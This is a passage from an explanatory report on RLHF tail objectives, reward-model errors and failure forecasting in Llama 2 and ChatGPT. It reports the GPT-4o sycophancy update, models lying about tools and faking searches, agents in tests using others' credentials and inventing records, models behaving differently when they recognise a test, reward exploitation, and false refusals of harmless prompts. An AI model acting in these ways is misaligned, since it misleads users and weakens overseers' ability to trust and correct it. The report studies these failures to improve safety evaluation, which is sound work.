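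RareTrap would need a single external surrogate, since the prompts would otherwise change with the model. It would also need a harm score that rises gradually, so that each round can start from slightly worse answers than the last. Chen and colleagues' method would need people to rate answers from both models, and would then compare how many answers each model has to discard to meet the same target.

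## What is known about deployed chat models: Llama 2 and ChatGPT

Researchers have tested tail objectives mostly on small open models, not on products with millions of users. However, Meta published some evidence about Llama 2's worst answers in 2023, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026. Both companies report that bad answers became rarer, but neither describes training on a quantile, CVaR or any other tail objective.

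### Llama 2: more safety data, a thinner tail

Meta released Llama 2, a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, in July 2023. The accompanying report, *Llama 2* (2023), calls safety a long-tail problem, in which a small number of very specific cases cause the difficulty. To see how the amount of safety data affects that tail, Meta's researchers trained six versions of the chat model. All six used the same set of roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, combined with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples.

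Two of Meta's own reward models scored the answers, one for safety on risky test prompts and the other for helpfulness on ordinary ones. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the left tail of the safety scores, pooled across all the safety test prompts, gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed about the same, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of helpfulness data.

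Meta describes this as an experiment on the RLHF stage, but the six models seem to come from supervised fine-tuning. Each started from the pretrained model and was trained for two epochs with Meta's recipe for supervised examples. If so, the tail shrank without any reward objective. In a separate comparison that did involve RLHF, Meta used two intermediate versions of the chat model, only one of which had been trained on adversarial prompts during RLHF. Adding those prompts reduced the share of responses with the lowest safety scores and left the distribution of helpfulness scores roughly unchanged.

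The safety reward model misses many unsafe answers, so an empty tail is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Meta treated answers scoring below 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, as unsafe. On the safety test set, 89% of the answers below this cutoff were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. The reward model was better at recognising large differences, agreeing with human raters on 94.3% of the pairs in which they found one answer significantly better, compared with 64.5% of all pairs.

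Human raters provided a more independent check. They judged answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts written by people, using a five-point scale, and a majority of three raters decided whether each answer violated the safety guidelines. Llama 2's chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than those of the other models tested, though still several per cent in some cases. Because the prompts were adversarial, the test could not measure failures that happen once in 10,000 ordinary conversations.

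Meta also measured how often testers found failures in the 7-billion-parameter model. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 successful attacks per person per hour. Meta used the prompts that testers found in further training, and each new candidate model resisted about 90% of the attacks that had worked on its predecessor. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to the kinds of attack that testers had already tried.

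### Meta changed the reward, but still maximised its average

Llama 2's RLHF combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ through a switch:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15, \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two answers to an ordinary prompt both score 0.9 for helpfulness, but one scores 0.16 for safety and the other 0.14. The first receives a reward of 0.9 and the second 0.14. This sudden drop resembles the penalty for missing a quantile target, although here the reward still depends on severity, since an answer that scores 0.01 for safety receives less than one that scores 0.14. Meta then rescaled the rewards and maximised their average, minus a KL penalty. This objective does not limit how often answers score below 0.15 for safety, and the size of the drop does not adjust when too many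 do.

Much of Meta's RLHF training for Llama 2 concentrated on the highest-scoring answers, whereas risk-averse RLHF keeps the lowest-scoring ones. Until the fourth version of its RLHF model, Meta used only rejection sampling, which draws several answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward.

One step in training Llama 2 did favour prompts that the model answered badly. Meta's researchers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an adversarial prompt, collected the answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. The instruction greatly improved answers that had scored poorly, but it could make good answers vague and full of generic concerns. The researchers therefore kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. This selects training examples that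 improve the tail, but the training is ordinary fine-tuning.

### More safety data also produced more false refusals

A model's average helpfulness can stay the same even if the model becomes less useful on a small number of prompts. Meta's researchers noticed that versions with more safety training answered some harmless questions more cautiously, so they trained a classifier to detect refusals. They applied it to the ordinary helpfulness prompts and to 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, which is a sweet.

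False refusals increased with safety data on both ordinary and borderline prompts. On ordinary prompts they remained rare, at about 0.05% with all the safety data. That is one in 2,000 answers, too few to noticeably change the helpfulness average. They were much more common on the borderline set, where words like "bomb" could trigger a refusal.

The violation rate from human safety ratings also doesn't measure how helpful a response is. Falcon, a competing open model, and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had violation rates of 3.88% and 4.45%, a difference within sampling error for about 2,000 prompts. But Falcon often gave only a sentence or two, which left little room for unsafe content and gave the user little help, and its average rating was much lower. Meta's later paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports violations and false refusals together. The largest Llama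 3 model had a significantly lower violation rate than a competing open model, but more false refusals.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

The evidence on Llama 2 comes from test prompts. For ChatGPT, OpenAI has also published estimates from users' conversations. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, OpenAI, 2025). *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), published later that month, reports the results.

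| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real traffic, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
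| Acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The first two rows show how often these subjects come up, not how often ChatGPT handles them badly. Calculating a failure rate would also require the share of answers in these conversations that were undesired, but OpenAI gives only the percentage by which that share fell in real traffic. If a tenth of the answers to messages about suicide had been undesired before the update, they would have made up 5 in 100,000 of all answers, and a 65% reduction would leave about 1.8 in 100,000. Any answer that does not fully comply with OpenAI's written guidelines counts as undesired, so the category may include minor lapses as well as dangerous advice.

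The evaluations in the table differ in their prompts, their graders and the models they compare. The automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, which OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad answers. The same guidelines shaped both the training and the automated grading, so the clinicians' reviews are a more useful check. However, OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and some of the wider group of more than 170 experts also wrote ideal answers for it. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers, comparing the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, so some of the improvement they found may have come from GPT-5 itself rather than the October update.

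The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. Disagreement could make the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose every answer has a correct verdict and each clinician independently gets it wrong 15% of the time, which would produce agreement of about 75%. If the true rate of undesired answers fell from 20% to 5%, the clinicians would record a fall from 29% to 18.5%, a reduction of 36% instead of 75%. Some disagreements probably reflect different professional opinions, in which case there is no single true rate to estimate.

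Estimates from real traffic also depend on a detector finding the relevant conversations among thousands of others. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can substantially affect the numbers. It also expects its definitions to change, so later figures may not be comparable.

To achieve these results, OpenAI had clinicians help define good and bad behaviour and write ideal answers, then trained the model further to follow those standards. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. In a later project, OpenAI gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety-relevant context to help it recognise risk that emerges over a long conversation. Everyday answers were broadly comparable with and without the summaries.

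### A refusal can itself be a very bad answer

ChatGPT's guidelines call for more than avoiding harmful advice. Someone who mentions suicide may need a calm reply and directions to human help, and a flat refusal provides neither. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) likewise defines the purpose of a safety test as establishing whether an answer makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be.

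Anthropic applies this to refusals. A model that declined every question about self-harm could do well on a test that counts refusals. Ryan quotes the company's objection in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and needless refusal separately.

Suppose that 1,000 messages about self-harm include 300 from people in immediate danger. A model that refuses all 1,000 gives no harmful instructions, so its violation rate is zero, but it fails the 300 people in danger. Another model gives harmful instructions twice and does not direct 20 people to help. Its violation rate is higher, but it fails in only 22 cases. A tail objective would rank the first model higher if its cost model scored every refusal as safe, because the refusals would be at the best end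 of the distribution.

Failure rates also depend on whether they are measured per message or per conversation. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in a simulated conversation. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with ten answers would fail 9.6% of the time. Real failures are not independent, because users often build up to a harmful request gradually, so the rate per conversation cannot be calculated from the rate per message alone.

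### Targeted data, changed rewards or a tail objective?

Targeted data is the best-supported explanation for Llama 2's thinner tail, because the six-model experiment varied the safety data and kept the helpfulness data fixed. Like a tail objective, targeted data gives more weight to difficult prompts. Suppose risky prompts make up 0.1% of real use but 10% of the training data, which was roughly the share of safety examples in the largest mixture. Training that maximises the average then gives each risky prompt about 100 times its natural weight. Risk-averse RLHF uses low scores to find difficult prompts, while Meta paid people to write them.

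Meta's changed reward may also have helped, but *Llama 2* does not compare models trained with and without the switch at 0.15, so the change's contribution is unknown.

For ChatGPT, even the broad causes of the reductions in bad answers are hard to separate. OpenAI introduced new training data, new grading standards and product changes at about the same time, and it does not describe the objective it optimised. The reductions are consistent with ordinary training on better examples. We cannot tell from them whether OpenAI used a tail objective, or whether one would have reduced bad answers further.

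### Forecasting failures by replaying real conversations

An improvement in one model may not carry over to the next, so developers also need to estimate failure rates before each release. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, the company describes a method called Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
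2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Use another language model to check the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour and to look for new ones.
4. Treat the share of bad answers as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. Once the new model is public, apply the same checks to its real conversations and compare the results.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026). It covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, as bad answers per 100,000.

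| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 after release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
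| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These are failure frequencies from a released chat model, which neither the Llama 2 report nor the October 2025 figures provide. The frequencies count bad answers but do not measure how bad each one is, so they cannot be used to calculate a CVaR.

Across the three forecast releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

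The forecast was also wrong about answers that encourage emotional reliance. It predicted a slightly lower rate than GPT-5.2's, but the rate rose to about two and a half times that of GPT-5.2. The models and grading differ from those in the October 2025 report, so this rise does not mean that the earlier improvement to ChatGPT's default model disappeared.

OpenAI's headline comparison is more favourable. When the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for the company's standard tests, which use difficult prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. These are 12 and seven correct predictions out of 13, so the simulation's advantage comes from five cases. Three of the five concern extremism. The rate of extremist answers in real conversations rose, fell and rose again, but the standard tests found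 none from any of the models, so they could not detect these changes.

The comparison includes only the kinds of harmful content that standard tests cover, so it excludes emotional reliance. Across all tracked categories with a large change, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

A simpler forecast is that each problem will remain as common as it was in the previous model. Williams and colleagues preregistered this as their main comparison for GPT-5.4, and the simulation did not beat it overall. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error, on their chosen measure, was slightly larger. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in eight. This result is of limited use for launch decisions because a developer cannot know before release which categories will change that much.

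Another advantage of simulation is that models find it harder to recognise as a test than they do written tests. When asked to classify conversations as real or as tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests as tests. Recognising a test can affect behaviour in surprising ways. In a later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI reports that models that often reason about how they are being overseen respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI also reports that models can sometimes recognise simulated conversations, particularly when another model has to invent the results of tools such as file searches.

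Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can make rougher forecasts from public ones. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons.

### Failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages

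Replaying conversations requires no special search for failures, which keeps the sample realistic but makes rare failures hard to find. OpenAI says the rarest failures this method can detect occur about once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a product that gave a billion answers a day would produce 5,000 failures daily.

The estimates quickly get worse below this level. If a failure occurs once in 10 million answers, about nine in ten simulations of a million answers each will miss it. A simulation that catches one failure will give an estimated rate of one in a million, which is ten times too high. We would need 100 million answers to expect even ten failures, and the grader would have to read them all with almost no false alarms.

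New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to detect, because nobody has written a grading instruction for them. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues designed their audit of about 700,000 real answers to rule out unknown problems that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 answers, assuming that the audit detects every problem that appears at least ten times. The audit found no new kinds of misalignment in GPT-5.4's conversations.

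Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the extra weight, much as importance sampling does for answers. This could help with rare failures on familiar kinds of prompt, but not with requests that are absent from the old conversations, such as those prompted by a new feature.

OpenAI also uses AI agents to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real traffic. According to OpenAI, an agent alters a task or its environment, observes how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. In these searches, models have used other people's credentials and invented records to replace lost ones. The agent keeps changing the conditions until something goes wrong, so its success rate does not estimate how often users would encounter the same failure.

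## When very bad answers score well: errors in the reward model

Tail objectives identify bad answers by their low scores, so they can only reduce failures that the reward model scores low. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how a serious fault can get through both training and testing while the metrics look good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode reports that the model also endorsed harmful statements. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On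 Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a mixture of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding flattery in check, but it does not explain what that signal measured. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. In a shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

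Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. Its user trials also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' liking for flattery could raise both the training reward and the trial results.

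### Why training on low scores misses the fault

Risk-averse RLHF discards high-scoring answers, the gradient of CVaR gives them no weight, and RePULSe searches only for low-scoring ones. If a flattering answer scores well, none of these methods directly makes it less likely.

A tail objective can make the effect of reward model errors worse. Suppose a user asks about a reckless business plan, and the reward model scores an honest warning 1 and enthusiastic praise 5. If a tenth of the model's answers are warnings and the rest are praise, the average score is 4.6 and CVaR at 0.1 is 1. Replacing every warning with praise raises the average by 0.4 and CVaR by 4, so the tail objective rewards removing the last honest answers ten times as strongly as the average does.

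OpenAI's description of the user ratings makes it likely that the update's flattering answers scored well in this way. Nobody outside the company can check this, because OpenAI has not published the scores of individual answers.

### One enormous false score

Flattery was common enough for users to notice within days, but a reward model can also make much rarer and larger mistakes. Suppose it correctly gives 999 of 1,000 answers a score of 5, but gives the remaining answer 1,000 when it should get -100. The average score is about 6, but it should be about 4.9. If training makes the bad answer twice as common, the average score rises to about 7, so ordinary RLHF strongly rewards the model for producing it more often.

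The worst tenth of the answers averages 5 whether the bad answer, with its false score of 1,000, appears once in 1,000 answers, twice or never. A left-tail objective therefore neither rewards nor penalises the bad answer. This offers some protection, because the false score cannot dominate an update that leaves it out. The protection is incomplete in risk-averse RLHF, which starts by training on whole batches. If the model already gives the bad answer before training, the objective does not train it to stop.

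Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty, which should limit this problem, can fail to do so. They write each score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a score above $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-kt}$ for every positive $k$. If the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, there is a policy with an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like.

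To construct one, take all the answers that score above $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. They then contribute at least $c$ points to the average, however large $t$ is. For large $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U > t)},$$

where the probability is the one under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost approaches zero.

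The table compares a heavy tail, where $P(U > t) = 1/t^3$, with a light one, where $P(U > t) = e^{-t}$. In every row, the answers above the threshold contribute at least 10 points to the average.

| Threshold $t$ | New share of answers above $t$ | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

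In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time and picks an output with an enormous score the rest of the time. If those scores are errors and true values have a light tail, the average true value hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that ordinary training would find them.

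They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light ones. The larger model's scores for text written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rare texts with enormous scores might still exist.

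Light tails are not enough to make a reward model safe to optimise. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if errors have light tails and are unrelated to true value, weakening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit. They think real errors probably are related to true value, and give an example of what can then go wrong. In their example, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on answers with true values between -1 and 1. The very highest scores then belong almost entirely to mediocre answers with large errors, and the average true value never rises above 1, however strongly one selects for high scores. The GPT-4o update looks more like this case than the heavy-tailed one, because the error apparently raised the scores of a whole style of answer.

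### A cap on scores or a stricter penalty

One defence against enormous scores is to cap them. With a cap of 10, the bad answer in the 1,000-answer example would add only 0.005 points to the average instead of about 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounded rewards prevent catastrophic Goodhart, though they distort training when huge values are real, as with profits from trading shares. Even with a cap, the bad answer would still score higher than all the good ones, so a left-tail objective would not penalise it.

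Another option is to change the KL penalty. Because it averages the logarithms of probability ratios, a huge ratio costs little if it affects few answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence instead. Its order-2 version is

$$D_2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

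For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, this rises from 9.2 to 13.8 as the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the rise in average score finite for a broad family of heavy tails, though not for power laws like the one in the table. The bound limits how far false scores can inflate the average, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers are good.

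In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on scores from a smaller reward model. They raised these scores to powers of up to 10 to create heavy tails artificially, and used a stronger reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality. With the KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With the Rényi penalty, it usually rose and then levelled off. They saw a similar contrast when a policy learned to exploit weaknesses in a reward model.

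All runs in the main experiment used the same penalty weight. Since a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty.

### Errors at the top and bottom of the scale

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that mistakes among high scores do the most damage in ordinary RLHF. Suppose the reference policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective takes 63% of its answers from the top tenth of the scores and 0.008% from the bottom tenth. Average quality therefore hardly changes if the reward model jumbles the order of the bottom tenth.

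Zhang, Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at both ends of the quality range. GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and a smaller model scored answers against it. They compared these scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences on 1,000 prompts. The better answers came from Qwen3-8B and the weaker ones from its base version.

| Checklist | Accuracy on pairs of better answers | Accuracy on pairs of weaker answers |
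|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined by comparing four pairs of very good answers | 49.2% | 68.9% |

Ties counted as mistakes, so accuracy below 50% does not mean that guessing would have done better. Training with the refined checklists also produced better policies. On a general set of prompts, the policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B was 38.7%, compared with 31.3% when training used the basic checklists. But the weaker answers were ordinary outputs from a base model, so higher accuracy on them is not evidence that the scorer can judge dangerous answers.

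Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about low scores in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They analyse a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. In this model, training generally makes an answer less likely if its score is below the current average, even if that score is wrong. They also prove that errors on improbable answers have little effect, which may seem to contradict the 1,000-answer example.

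The size of the error explains the difference. In the simplest version of their model, training favours an answer at a rate equal to its probability times the gap between its score and the average. The bad answer has a probability of 0.001 and a gap of 994, which gives a rate of about 1. If its false score were 6 instead of 1,000, the rate would be about 0.001. Shang and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between -1 and 1, which rules out errors as large as this one.

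A tail objective is more sensitive than an average to errors in the scores of bad answers. Suppose the average score is 5, the cutoff for the worst tenth is 1, and the reward model gives a catastrophic answer a score of 3 instead of the correct -50. Ordinary RLHF still discourages the answer because 3 is below the average, but a CVaR objective at 0.1 does not, because 3 is above the cutoff.

### How accurate are reward models on very bad answers?

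Direct measurements of these errors are scarce, and overall accuracy can hide them. If one test pair in 1,000 contains a severe failure, a reward model can get every such pair wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time.

Some reward models have failed much easier tests. *RewardBench* (2024) identified models that tended to score compliance above refusal, even for requests that a chat model should refuse. Models that rank highly on its leaderboard can make similar mistakes. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork ranked tenth in January 2025, but in one example from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), it gave an answer a higher score when the answer included a claim to be able to help with harmful activities. It lowered the score when the researchers added detailed harmful content, so it did not simply reward harm.

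*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) provides the closest test of accuracy among bad answers. It measures how often a model picks the safer of two examples when violations differ in severity. The paper's own reward model was the most accurate by a substantial margin. Removing parts of its training showed that most of this gain came from examples with different degrees of severity. But the same procedure produced those examples and most of the test pairs, so the reward model might do worse on unfamiliar failures.

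### Better labels for severe failures

Some researchers label how severe a failure is. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) grades harm on four levels, from none to large-scale casualties or economic losses. The five-point scale in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures the harm that an answer would enable, so a refusal gets the lowest rating however harmful the request was.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) used a language model to grade unsafe answers by the severity and likelihood of harm. After training that favoured safe help over flat refusals, the remaining failures were less severe and tended to contain less practical detail. This is evidence that severity labels are useful for evaluation, and the *Configurable Reward Model* results suggest that they also help train a scorer.

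Neither use of labels helps with a failure that nobody has labelled. If people review only low-scoring answers, they will miss bad answers that score well, so they also need to review high-scoring ones. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for users and more weight for hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when trials with users look good. This change seems sensible, because the testers' unease had been the only warning before the release.

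### Several scorers and pessimistic scores

Reward models can score the same answer very differently. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten open reward models to score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer, and such differences can expose errors.

Suppose three reward models score the bad answer from the earlier example at 1,000, 5 and -20. The average is about 328, which makes the answer look excellent. If training instead uses the lowest score, -20, the answer falls into the left tail, where a tail objective can act on it.

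Taking the lowest score from several reward models works only if the models make different mistakes. If three models each miss 20% of severe failures independently, only 0.8% of severe failures get past all three. If they learned the same mistakes from similar data, that figure could be close to 20%. Using the lowest score also creates false alarms. If ten models each wrongly give low scores to 1% of good answers, and their errors are independent, 9.6% of good answers would get a low score, enough to fill most of the lowest-scoring tenth.

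OpenAI already used several reward signals for GPT-4o, so how a developer combines them also matters. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores -2 and 3. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 1.6 against -1. With 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1 against 0.8. A tail objective applied to the combined score would then miss the flattery, but a separate limit on the primary signal would still catch it. This supports setting a target for each reward, as quantile-guided alignment allows. OpenAI has not published its weights, so it is unclear whether a separate limit would have prevented the GPT-4o problem.

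Pessimistic scoring can also work with a single reward model that predicts a range of scores. In the jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, low quantiles identified harmful answers much better than means did. But if nearly everyone gives flattery a thumbs-up and the harm comes later, even the low end of the predicted ratings will be high.
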